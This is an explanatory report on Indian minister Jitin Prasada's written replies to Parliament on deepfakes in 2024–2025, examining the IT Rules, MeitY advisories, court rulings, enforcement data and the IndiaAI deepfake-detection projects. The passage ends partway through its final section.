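# Jitin Prasada's replies to Parliament on deepfakes and AI misinformation, 2024–2025

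## What are these written replies, and what did they say about deepfakes?

Jitin Prasada became a junior minister (Minister of State) at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) in June 2024, serving under the cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. Part of his job was to answer questions from members of Parliament in writing. Between July 2024 and December 2025, he gave at least eleven written replies that dealt with deepfakes (audio, video or images made or altered with AI to pass for real) or with the rules for AI more broadly.

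Members of the directly elected Lok Sabha and the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can question ministers in two main ways. A starred question, marked with an asterisk on the list, gets an oral answer in the chamber, and members can then ask follow-up questions. An unstarred question gets only a written answer. The member submits it at least 15 days ahead, normally in lettered parts, and the secretariat of the House gives it a number and a date. Ministry officials draft the answer, which enters the record under the minister's name. If the answer skips a part, the member can do little except submit another question.

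Prasada's answers rest on Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post if the intermediary meets certain duties. An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content, such as a social media platform. The protection is called safe harbour, and the duties are called due diligence. According to *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a study by the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, these duties include stating in the user agreement what people may not upload and acting quickly to remove unlawful content. The IT Rules 2021, made under the Act, set out the details.

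Suppose a user uploads a fabricated clip of an actor endorsing a loan app. The uploader may have committed an offence, such as cheating by personation. The platform has a defence against liability as long as it has done its due diligence. If it has not, it loses that defence but is not automatically fined. The actor or the police must still bring a case against the platform under some other law, and win. Prasada's early replies refer to that second step as "consequential action or prosecution as provided under any extant law".

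### Wording carried over from Chandrasekhar

Most of this language predated Prasada's appointment. His predecessor, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, answered at least four questions on deepfakes. The first reply, MeitY's *Complaints of Deepfake Technique* (2023), came on 6 December 2023. *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024) and *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024) followed in early February 2024.

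The last of these, dated 9 February, is the closest match. Chandrasekhar wrote that the IT Rules "cast specific legal obligations on intermediaries, including social media intermediaries and platforms". He then described the duty to remove misinformation, patently false information and deepfakes, and warned that platforms that fail to comply "lose their safe harbour protection under section 79". Prasada's reply to question No. 1484 on 31 July 2024, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has the same clauses in the same order. The most visible edit is at the end, where "any extant law" replaces Chandrasekhar's mention of the Indian Penal Code. A new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, had replaced the Penal Code on 1 July, so officials were probably just removing an outdated reference.

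MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), the reply to No. 538 on 29 November 2024, also repeated Chandrasekhar's sentence "Deepfakes are another form of misinformation powered by AI", with the abbreviation spelled out, but omitted much of the detail he had given in February. Chandrasekhar had set out seven numbered duties, several with deadlines in hours, and had told the House that MeitY was regularly monitoring compliance. Prasada wrote only that platforms must act "within the timelines prescribed".

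The wording Prasada inherited from Chandrasekhar matters most in a reply that seemed to announce something new. On 31 July 2024, the same day as No. 1484, Prasada gave the Lok Sabha a separate answer on deepfakes. Nagar (2024), in *Govt consulting stakeholders on framing fresh legislation to combat deepfake menace*, took it as a sign that a new law might be coming. By Nagar's account, Prasada said the ministry was receiving input on changes to existing law and on the need for fresh legislation. Chandrasekhar had used almost exactly those words on 9 February, but his next sentence began with "Accordingly" and turned to the IT Rules of 2021, which were by then three years old. There were other reasons to expect new rules that summer (Chandrasekhar had promised some in January), but the repeated sentence about input was weak evidence for them.

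Ministries can reasonably reuse approved text, since an answer to Parliament is a formal statement and a new phrase can look like a new policy. The replies of July and August 2024 therefore reveal little about any new thinking under Prasada, though the later additions and deletions are more informative.

### The replies from July 2024 to December 2025

Parliament's archives hold the full text of five of the eleven replies. Two are Nos. 1484 and 538, and the other three, all from MeitY, are No. 1332, *Integration of AI in Public Service Delivery* (2024); No. 2463, *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025); and No. 533, *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता का दुरुपयोग* ("Misuse of artificial intelligence", 2025), which is in Hindi.

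The other six replies come from press reports and one official release. The news agency IANS covered the earliest in *Centre to ensure safe & trusted AI, Internet platforms must curb deepfakes*, and Nagar covered the second answer of 31 July. Telangana Today's *Deepfakes* (2025) reports a reply from early April 2025. Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats* appears to give the full text of the August 2025 reply, and The Tribune's *India well-equipped to tackle evolving online harms, cyber crimes* gives the day. Storyboard18 (2025) reported one of the two December 2025 replies, and the government's Press Information Bureau published the other as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

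MeitY's dated replies were all given on Wednesdays in the Lok Sabha and Fridays in the Rajya Sabha. The reply that IANS covered on 25 July 2024 was therefore probably given on Wednesday 24 July, and the one that Telangana Today covered on Saturday 5 April 2025 was probably given on Friday 4 April. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the press coverage or official release.

| Date | House and number | What the member asked | What Prasada cited | Source |
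| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 July 2024 | Lok Sabha, – | – | IT Rules, loss of safe harbour, data protection act | IANS |
| 31 July 2024 | Lok Sabha, 1484 | How the government regulates AI, checks algorithms, manages risks and consults | IT Rules, loss of safe harbour, data protection act, IndiaAI Mission, advisory group on AI regulation | MeitY |
| 31 July 2024 | Lok Sabha, – | – | Input on possible new legislation, IT Rules, complaints and appeals | Nagar |
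| 2 August 2024 | Rajya Sabha, 1332 | Ethical guidelines, a mechanism to flag fake and AI-generated content, Indian language models, AI in public services | IT Rules, loss of safe harbour, IndiaAI Mission, translation and computing projects | MeitY |
| 29 November 2024 | Rajya Sabha, 538 | Current measures against deepfakes, and frameworks under consideration | IT Act offences, IT Rules, complaints and appeals, advisories | MeitY |
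| 21 March 2025 | Rajya Sabha, 2463 | Privacy and bias in AI | IT Act, data protection act, draft governance report, Safe and Trusted AI pillar, IT Rules, loss of safe harbour, advisories | MeitY |
| 4 April 2025 (probable) | Rajya Sabha, – | – | IT Act offences, IT Rules, complaints and appeals, advisories | Telangana Today |
| 23 July 2025 | Lok Sabha, 533 | Legal framework for AI misuse, new offences, agencies, prosecutions, a timetable | Safe and Trusted AI pillar, IT Act, criminal code, data protection act, IT Rules, advisories, advisory group | MeitY |
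| 8 August 2025 | Rajya Sabha, – | – | IT Act, IT Rules, data protection act, criminal code, two dated advisories, police and complaint portals | Digital Terminal |
| Reported 10 December 2025 | – | – | IndiaAI Mission, AI Governance Guidelines | Storyboard18 |
| 19 December 2025 | Rajya Sabha, – | – | AI Governance Guidelines, IT Act, data protection act, research on deepfake detection | Press Information Bureau |

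The list is surely incomplete. CeRAI counted between 80 and 100 questions on AI to all ministries in the 2024 winter session, which lasted under four weeks.

Vaishnaw himself answered a starred question in the winter session of 2025 about the safety of private photos and data that people give to AI apps. His statement of 3 December, MeitY's Hindi answer to starred question No. 46 (2025), is more specific than any reply Prasada had given on deepfakes. In it, Vaishnaw mentioned an advisory of 21 November 2025, draft amendments that would require labels on AI-made content, and three funded projects on deepfake detection.

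### When each claim appears

The IT Rules already list misinformation among the content that platforms must act against, so if deepfakes are misinformation, the rules cover them without amendment. Among the full replies, Prasada explicitly called deepfakes misinformation only once, in No. 538. The two full replies from the summer of 2024 list deepfakes and misinformation separately. His emphasis had shifted by August 2025, when his reply, as Digital Terminal printed it, opened with the damage that deepfakes do to "a person's dignity, reputation, and right to privacy". This arguably describes fake sexual images better than "misinformation" does, because they harm their subjects even if every viewer knows they are fake.

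A second claim, that the law makes no distinction by technology, seems to be new. Chandrasekhar's replies of 6 December and 9 February do not contain it, and neither do Prasada's from the summer of 2024. It appears in November, in the statement that the IT Act and its rules do not distinguish AI-made information from other information "for the purpose of defining offences". Read strictly, that qualifier limits the claim to what counts as a crime, and leaves open whether anyone can find the culprit or whether a platform can spot the fake. Telangana Today's account of the April 2025 reply still includes the qualifier. In August, Prasada left it out, called the laws "technology-neutral" and concluded that "AI-based harms are also actionable under current laws", which is a much broader claim.

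The safe harbour warning faded from the replies during the same months in which Prasada's description of the law grew more confident. It was the main point in July and August 2024, was missing from No. 538, and returned in March 2025 as the loss of "the exemption from liability". In July 2025, Prasada wrote that platforms that fail in their duties face action or prosecution under existing law, but he did not mention safe harbour. The August 2025 reply mentions Section 79, but as a power to send platforms removal notices.

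Advisories are letters in which MeitY reminds intermediaries of their duties or asks for further steps. Chandrasekhar had said that the ministry was "directing" platforms in its letter of 26 December 2023, and that they "have been warned". Prasada left advisories out of Nos. 1484 and 1332. In November 2024 he mentioned them as letters about compliance in the use of AI models. From March 2025 the usual verb was "reminded", and in August he gave dates for the first time, 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024. Two of the four directions he listed in August, on removing impersonations and on obeying the Grievance Appellate Committees (government-appointed bodies that hear users' appeals against platforms' decisions), repeat Chandrasekhar's list of February 2024 word for word.

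The best-known phrase in the series, "well-equipped", appears in the reply of 8 August 2025 and in none of the other full texts. The reply uses it to describe the "cyber legal framework" and the bodies that support it, while The Tribune's headline applies it to India. Members had been asking for some time whether the law was adequate. In December 2023, Vandana Chavan asked whether present laws were "exhaustive", in a question published as MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023).

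Prasada's position on 19 December 2025 was more guarded. According to the Press Information Bureau release, he cited the government's new AI Governance Guidelines for the view that India does not need a "horizontal" AI law (one law for AI in every sector) "at this stage". That view is compatible with narrower rules on deepfakes, and draft labelling amendments were already out. In March 2026, a month after MeitY amended the rules, he sounded confident again. The news report *New IT Rules To Curb Harmful Social Media Reels, Deepfakes* quotes him calling the existing framework "robust and fully capable" of dealing with misuse of social media.

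The government funds research through the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, one of seven parts of the IndiaAI Mission. The mission is its main AI programme, with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees). Prasada described the mission in Nos. 1484 and 1332 without naming the pillar, and in No. 538 he mentioned neither. The pillar had come up in Parliament before March 2025, however. CeRAI found that MeitY's replies in the winter session of 2024 referred to it and to eight selected projects.

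In No. 2463, the March reply, Prasada named the pillar and listed the themes of the eight projects, including machine unlearning (making a trained model forget data), bias mitigation and algorithm auditing. The list did not include deepfake detection, but it suited the question, which was about privacy and bias. In July 2025 he cited the same eight projects in No. 533, but they suited that question much less well because deepfakes were the first risk the member mentioned.

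### Two questions beside their answers

Sumitra Balmik's question No. 1332 had four parts, which Prasada answered together. In part (b), she asked whether the government had set up any mechanism "to flag fake and AI generated news, content, graphics and videos" and, if so, for details. He wrote that platforms must remove prohibited misinformation and deepfakes, and that they lose safe harbour if they fail to do so. The rest of the reply, well over half of the text, describes the IndiaAI Mission, a translation programme, a shared computing platform and a government centre for AI.

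A flag tells viewers that a clip is fake or machine-made, and the clip may stay up, whereas removal applies to content that someone has already identified as unlawful. Removal therefore does nothing for viewers of lawful AI-made videos, which Balmik's wording plainly included. Prasada did not say whether a mechanism existed. He also did not mention the advisories, although Nagar had noted the day before that one of them dealt with labels for AI models still under trial. A sympathetic reader could take the duty to remove content as the closest thing the government had to a mechanism, but in that case the direct answer to part (b) was no.

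No. 538 is easier to assess because it had only two parts, both about deepfakes. Iranna Kadadi asked about current measures and, separately, about the "legislative or regulatory frameworks that are being considered". Prasada's answer to the first part was reasonably full. It listed the relevant offences in the IT Act by section number, the duties of platforms, the route for complaints and appeals, and the advisories. It did not answer the second part. Every measure it described was already in force, and it mentioned no plan, draft or consultation. Almost a year earlier, in MeitY's *Potential Dangers Posed by AI Tools* (2023), K.C. Venugopal had also asked what frameworks the government was considering.

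The ministry could have given Kadadi a partial answer in one sentence by mentioning an advisory group on an India-specific regulatory framework for AI. Prasada had told the Lok Sabha about the group in July, in No. 1484. CeRAI found that MeitY mentioned it again in other replies during the same winter session as Kadadi's question, and a subcommittee of the group published a draft report on 7 January 2025, less than six weeks after he got his answer. The group's subject was AI in general, while Kadadi had asked about deepfakes, but the draft report did discuss malicious synthetic media.

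Replies that left members' questions unanswered began before Prasada. In December 2023 four members asked whether the government had received any complaints about deepfakes, and Chandrasekhar neither confirmed that it had nor gave a number. In July 2025 Kodikunnil Suresh asked in question No. 533 about prosecutions for AI-related wrongdoing and the timetable for an AI governance framework. The reply begins with the annual revenue of India's IT industry (more than $250 billion) and the country's place in global AI rankings, and it gives neither a count of cases nor a date. MeitY was more direct in the winter session of 2024, when it was asked about data breaches and misuse of personal information involving AI. According to CeRAI, it replied that the national crime records bureau had no information on them.

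## Which legal duties and advisories were in force in 2024 and 2025?

Prasada cited about a dozen measures in these replies. Some bound platforms throughout 2024 and 2025. Others were only advice, or were general criminal laws that apply to a deepfake only when it also amounts to fraud, obscenity or some other offence. The main duties in the data protection act, which he cited repeatedly, had not yet taken effect.

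| Measure | Status in 2024 and 2025 | What it meant for a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT Rules, rule 3(1)(b) | Binding and in force | Platforms must make reasonable efforts against impersonation and knowing misinformation |
| IT Rules, rule 3(2)(b) | Binding and in force | Removal within 24 hours of a complaint about sexual or impersonating images |
| IT Rules, rule 3(1)(d) | Binding and in force | Removal within 36 hours of a court order or government notice |
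| IT Rules, rule 3A | Binding and in force | Appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee |
| IT Rules, rule 7 | Binding and in force | Loss of safe harbour for breaking the rules |
| Government fact-check clause of April 2023 | Not in force, apart from about a day in March 2024 | None |
| Advisories of December 2023 and March 2024 | Not binding in themselves | Reminders of the rules, plus requests for labels or metadata |
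| IT Act, sections 66C to 67B | In force but general | Police can prosecute the uploader |
| Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, sections 111 and 353 | In force but general, from July 2024 | Covers organised crime and false statements that cause public mischief |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Main duties not yet in force | None before May 2027 |
| CERT-In advisory of November 2024 | Not binding | Guidance on protection against deepfakes |
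| Sahyog portal | In force but general | A channel for government removal notices |

### A complaint under the rules of the time

Suppose a woman in March 2025 found a sexual video on a large social media platform with her face put on another person's body. Her rights against the platform would come from MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), as updated to 6 April 2023.

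Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of content that platforms must tell users not to post. The video fits at least two, since it is obscene and impersonates her. It probably also counts as misinformation if the uploader knew it was fake. Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to keep such content off their services, but the rules don't define that phrase. The rules are more specific about depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, real or simulated, which large platforms must "endeavour" to find with automated tools. The process for most sexual deepfakes of adults therefore starts with a complaint.

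The person shown in a video can complain to the platform, or someone else can complain for her. Under rule 3(2)(b), the platform then has 24 hours to take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the video or disable access to it. The rule covers material that on its face shows the person nude or in a sexual act, or that impersonates her, "including artificially morphed images". Because it covers genuine sexual images too, the platform does not have to work out whether the video is fake. The phrase about morphed images dates from the original rules of February 2021, nearly three years before Chandrasekhar's first reply on deepfakes, and is the best support in the rules for the view that existing law already covered deepfakes.

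A platform has 24 hours to act on a deepfake that impersonates someone, even if it shows the person fully dressed and recommending a loan app. A fabricated video of a riot that impersonates nobody comes under the misinformation clause, and the platform has 72 hours to resolve a complaint about it.

If the platform refuses to remove the sexual video, she has 30 days to appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee. She can also appeal if the platform ignores her. Each committee has a chairperson and two other members and handles appeals entirely online. According to an interview in *The Grievance Appellate Committee*, a study by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, the government added identity checks through Aadhaar, the national ID scheme, because it expected a very large number of appeals. These checks may deter someone who already feels exposed.

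A committee must "endeavour" to decide an appeal within 30 days. If the platform rejects a complaint on 4 March and the complainant appeals the same day, the target date is 3 April, so a remedy meant to take one day can take a month. The platform must obey the committee's order and publish a report on its compliance.

She can also go to court, or ask the police to have an authorised agency notify the platform. Under rule 3(1)(d), the platform must remove unlawful content within 36 hours of receiving the order or notice, but getting one adds to her wait. Once a large platform has removed something under this rule, it must also try to detect exact copies. It has no such duty when it removes something after a complaint under rule 3(2)(b), so she may have to report each new upload.

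A platform that removes a video under the 2021 Rules must keep the video and its records for 180 days for investigators. Under Rule 7, a platform loses its safe harbour if it does not follow the Rules. These duties applied throughout 2024 and 2025, although JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) counted seventeen petitions against the Rules pending in the Delhi High Court.

### What remained of the April 2023 amendment

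Prasada cited the amendment of 6 April 2023 in No. 538 and referred to it again by year in August 2025. Most of it concerns online gaming, but two smaller changes help someone in the woman's position. Platforms must make reasonable efforts themselves as well as restrain their users, and she can appeal when a platform misses its deadline.

The amendment also added a government fact-check provision to the misinformation clause, rule 3(1)(b)(v). Platforms would have had to make reasonable efforts against any content about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit identified as fake, false or misleading. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the provision in the Bombay High Court. The Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024) gives the history up to March 2024. The government promised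 not to set up the unit while the case was running. Two judges disagreed about the provision on 31 January 2024, and on 11 March a third judge declined to block it while the case continued. MeitY named the unit by notification on 20 March, and the Supreme Court stayed the notification the next day.

The Supreme Court stayed the notification but not the provision itself. This had much the same effect as staying the provision, because the Bombay judges had already observed that the provision could not operate without a unit. The unit therefore had legal standing for about a day.

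On 26 September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck the provision down in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters*, following the third judge's opinion of 20 September. He had found that it violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and freedom of trade, and that it went beyond the IT Act. He also considered the phrase "fake or false or misleading" too vague without a definition.

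The judgment removed only the 2023 addition to the clause. The older text still covered content that misleads people about where a message came from, or that "knowingly and intentionally" communicates misinformation. When Prasada answered No. 538 two months later, MeitY's text described this surviving part correctly but cited the April 2023 amendment without mentioning the judgment. The omission made little practical difference for most deepfakes, because the removed provision covered only government business and would not have helped a private person.

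A user who forwards a deepfake believing it is real does not meet the "knowingly and intentionally" test, and a platform can rarely tell what a user believed. The ban on impersonation has no such condition, so it is the stronger basis for removing a deepfake of a real person.

Defending the fact-check provision at the Supreme Court hearing, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said that Section 69A of the IT Act, which lets the government block content, was "not entirely adequate" for dealing with false news online. He was talking about only that power, and he was speaking as an advocate for the provision. But Prasada's August 2025 reply listed Section 69A among the laws that dealt with deepfakes, without any such reservation.

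### What the three advisories asked for

MeitY sent the first of the three main advisories on 26 December 2023. In February 2024, it told the Lok Sabha that platforms were to identify and remove deepfakes, make reporting simple and tell users about the criminal penalties. Platforms were also to keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. According to Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), a government summary, platforms had to remind users of the banned content at every login and upload. The IT Rules require a reminder only once a year.

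The second advisory followed a row over answers Google's AI gave users about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the newspaper Udayavani reported. In its 1 March advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry also asked for a compliance report within 15 days. Start-ups objected strongly, according to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*. Chandrasekhar then said on X that the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups, although the letter was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms.

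MeitY replaced the previous advisory with a third on 15 March 2024. The new advisory dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a compliance report, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms still had to warn users that untested models could be unreliable.

The new advisory also kept the request about labels and metadata for services whose software lets users create or alter content that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reports that these services could either label the content or embed a unique identifier in it. If a user later changed the content, the metadata was supposed to make it possible to identify that user or the computer involved.

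This would have done little to help the woman in the example. A service that only hosts a video made elsewhere has no obvious duty under that paragraph, and a service that makes such videos could choose metadata that viewers would not see. The letter also did not define "deepfake", and many toolmakers never received it. Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* says that it went to eight large platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and ShareChat, but not to Adobe or the Indian AI developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim.

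### Did the advisories bind anyone?

The government held that the advisories had legal consequences. In February 2024, Chandrasekhar told the Lok Sabha that a platform ignoring the December advisory would breach the IT Rules and "automatically" lose its exemption from liability. No. 538 describes the advisories on AI models as "issued under" the IT Rules.

Critics questioned the advisories' legal force. IAPP's article points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on both March letters, notes that neither identifies the provision that gave MeitY the power to issue it. Tripathy considered the permission requirement arguably an overreach, since nothing in the IT Act provides for licensing AI. She also found the request for metadata onerous and short on detail. But much of the 15 March letter explains duties already in rule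 3, and she warned that a platform that ignored those parts could break the rule itself.

The text of the IT Rules mostly supports the critics. Rule 13 provides for "guidance and advisories", but it is in the part on news and video publishers, which another ministry administers. The part on intermediaries has no equivalent provision. Rule 4(9) lets MeitY demand information from large social media platforms, so the 15-day report had a plausible legal basis in their case, but the permission requirement had none.

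Tripathy's distinction seems right. A platform that left the woman's video up after her complaint would risk its safe harbour because of rule 3(2)(b), with or without an advisory. Failing to add metadata, however, would have broken no specific rule before the labelling amendment of February 2026. The government's best reply is that "reasonable efforts" is an open phrase, and a court might look to an advisory to decide what it requires. That would make the advisories relevant evidence, but still not law.

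CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team, issued an advisory in November 2024. It covered deepfake threats and the measures people should follow to stay protected, according to Digital Terminal's text of the August 2025 reply. The advisory was guidance and did not create a right to have a video removed.

### The data protection act and the criminal law

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, it was not operational until November 2025. Even then, MeitY's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) started only the definitions, some administrative sections and the provisions setting up a Data Protection Board. The duties to obtain consent and protect data, and the penalties for breaching them, start 18 months after the notification was published.

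The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*, gives the compliance deadline as 14 May 2027, counting from the rules' publication on 14 November 2025. Vaishnaw had said he wanted to shorten the transition, but Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026) still gave May 2027 as the deadline in September 2026.

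None of the act was therefore in force when Prasada cited it in 2024, or in March, July and August 2025. The August reply was the most misleading, because it said that deepfakes using personal data without consent "can attract penalties under this Act". The penalties did not apply then, and still did not at the end of 2025. The replies were right that the government had enacted the law, but they presented it as a safeguard already in effect.

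The criminal offences were in force, but they target the uploader and do not by themselves get a video removed. Section 66D of the IT Act, which suits the fake loan advertisement, punishes cheating by personation with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, as MeitY told Vandana Chavan in December 2023. Section 67A, on sexually explicit material, fits the sexual video better because the offence does not depend on whether the scene is real. Section 66E punishes publishing images of a person's private areas without consent, so it fits poorly when the body shown is someone else's.

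The two sections of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita are narrower than the August reply implies. Section 353 concerns false statements that can cause public mischief or fear, so it could cover the fabricated riot but would rarely cover an attack on one private person. Section 111 concerns organised crime, so it does not cover someone acting alone.

### The Sahyog portal and the Karnataka ruling

Sahyog is an online system through which government agencies and police forces send removal notices to platforms. The Ministry of Home Affairs launched it in 2024, after the Delhi High Court noted that platforms needed to comply faster. The notices rely on Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act and rule 3(1)(d), so platforms have 36 hours to comply.

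X Corp, the owner of the social network X, challenged the Sahyog system in the Karnataka High Court. SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* sets out both sides' arguments. Citing *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, X argued that officials could order removal only with a court order or through Section 69A, whose blocking procedure has safeguards. It also argued that Section 79(3)(b) describes when a platform loses its protection and gives officials no separate power to block anything. The government replied that Sahyog was a tool for cooperation against unlawful content, and that an American company could not claim free speech rights reserved for Indian citizens.

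The court ruled for the government on 24 September 2025. It upheld the portal, agreed that X could not invoke free speech rights, and held that *Shreya Singhal* did not control the 2021 Rules because that judgment dealt with an earlier set of rules. SFLC.in objects that the court never properly examined the argument about Section 79(3)(b) and omitted key points from the intervenors, Indian digital publishers who could claim free speech rights themselves. X has appealed.

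Prasada had cited Sahyog in August, while the case was pending, and the ruling supported his position. MeitY then tightened the procedure by amending the rules so that, from 15 November 2025, only senior officers could issue these notices.

### What the enforcement figures cover

The most complete figures are for the Grievance Appellate Committees. By January 2025 they had received 2,322 appeals and resolved 2,081, granting the user relief in 980, according to India Bureaucracy's *Grievance Appellate Committee workshop organised by MeitY to enhance grievance redressal framework* (2025), a reprint of a government press release. SFLC.in found that by 26 November they had received 5,989 and disposed of 5,815. The published totals do not separate appeals about deepfakes from those about blocked accounts, copyright and other matters.

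The committees' orders are not public. SFLC.in requested them and the names of the platforms involved under India's freedom of information law, but MeitY's cyber law division replied that it did not keep that information. The press release praises platforms for "active compliance", but one person SFLC.in interviewed said platforms did not honour the committees' orders.

Figures for government notices also don't show how many concerned deepfakes. SFLC.in learned through another information request that agencies had sent 179 requests through Sahyog to nine of the 66 registered intermediaries. X alone reported receiving 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complying with 26,641, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. Given the gap, either most requests to X must have arrived by other routes or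 the two counts must use different units.

Rule 4(1)(d) requires large platforms to publish monthly reports on complaints and removals, but not to count deepfakes separately. Chavan asked in 2023 whether the government audited how long platforms took to remove objectionable content, and the reply gave no figures. There is no published national total of deepfakes removed under the IT Rules, and no published case of a platform losing safe harbour over a deepfake.

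The second gap is easier to explain than the first, because the question of safe harbour arises only when someone brings a case. Mehta told the Supreme Court that the platform could then defend itself, with a court as the "ultimate arbiter". Opposing him, the senior lawyer Darius Khambata argued that platforms would rarely let a dispute reach court, because they would rather take the content down than risk losing their protection. If he is right, the threat of losing safe harbour could work well even if nobody brings a case. Without removal figures, nobody outside the platforms can tell how often it has led them to remove deepfakes.

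## What had the Safe and Trusted AI pillar produced?

By the end of 2025, the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had selected thirteen research projects, three of them on deepfakes. The government announced those three on 7 October 2025, after Prasada had given nine of his eleven replies. As of summer 2026, it had apparently published no test results for them and named no users. MeitY had also funded an earlier deepfake detector outside the pillar. Some law enforcement agencies had it for testing by November 2024, but Prasada's full replies from that year don't mention it.

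### The pillar's share of the budget

India's cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) includes MeitY's budget table, with amounts in crore (one crore is ten million). It is the 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the parliamentary committee that examines the ministry's work.

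| Part of the mission | Rs crore over five years | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

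The pillar's share comes to about 205 million rupees over five years, a fifth of what the mission set aside for overheads and contingency. The industrialist SP Oswal lost Rs 7 crore (70 million rupees) to scammers posing as government officials, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY's CERT-In trials anti-deepfake tech to combat AI-driven scams*. His loss equals about a third of the pillar's five-year budget.

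The money also has to cover more than work on deepfakes. The ministry told the committee that the pillar supports "Responsible AI projects", including tools made in India, checklists for developers to assess their own systems, and governance guidelines.

Still, the small budget is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because this kind of research is cheap. MeitY's earlier project on detecting fake speech had a budget of about 4.8 million rupees over three years, according to a ministry status report quoted in the Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024). The pillar could pay for more than forty projects of that size, so money was probably a smaller problem than timing.

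### Two calls for proposals

CDO Magazine's *IndiaAI Mission Picks 8 Responsible AI Projects* (2024) reported on 24 October that the mission had chosen eight projects from the first call. Prasada cited the same eight in March 2025, and none of them is on deepfake detection. The closest in name is synthetic data generation, but that usually means making artificial records so that developers can train or test a model without using real people's data.

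The second call, which opened on 10 December 2024, did cover deepfake detectors. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, said in a notice that the tools should allow "real-time identification and mitigation of deepfakes". According to Inc42's *MeitY Seeks Proposal To Build AI-Powered Deepfake Detection Tool*, the ministry wanted them to combine deep learning with provenance techniques, which check a file's origin and history.

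A committee that included technical experts picked five projects from over 400 proposals. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced them ten months after the call opened. The table lists all thirteen projects by theme. Some details of the first eight come from *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a ministry release by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep. A dash marks a project that the summary does not name.

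| Call | Theme | Project or institution | On deepfakes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | No |
| First | Synthetic data generation | – | No |
| First | Bias mitigation | NIT Raipur, medical AI | No |
| First | Ethical AI frameworks | – | No |
| First | Privacy-enhancing tools | IIT Delhi | No |
| First | Explainable AI | DIAT, security | No |
| First | AI governance testing | – | No |
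| First | Algorithm auditing | – | No |
| Second | Deepfake detection | Saakshya, IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Yes |
| Second | Deepfake detection | AI Vishleshak, IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services | Yes |
| Second | Deepfake detection | Real-time voice detector, IIT Kharagpur | Yes |
| Second | Bias mitigation | Gender bias in farming chatbots and similar models, Digital Futures Lab and Karya | No |
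| Second | Security testing | Anvil, Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | No |

When Prasada cited the pillar in March and July 2025, it had no deepfake projects, only proposals awaiting a decision. It had three projects by December, when he mentioned research on deepfake detection.

Some later coverage overstated the number of deepfake detection projects. On 30 July 2026, IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reported Prasada as telling the Lok Sabha that the government had approved "13 responsible AI projects for deepfake detection". The correct number is three. Thirteen is the total for both calls, and the other ten projects deal with matters such as bias, privacy and security testing. The ministry's release of 27 July seems to have been correct, since Ease My Prep's summary of it lists deepfake detection as one of several themes. The error may have been introduced when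 someone shortened the official text.

### What the three detectors are for

Official descriptions of the three projects say little more than their titles do.

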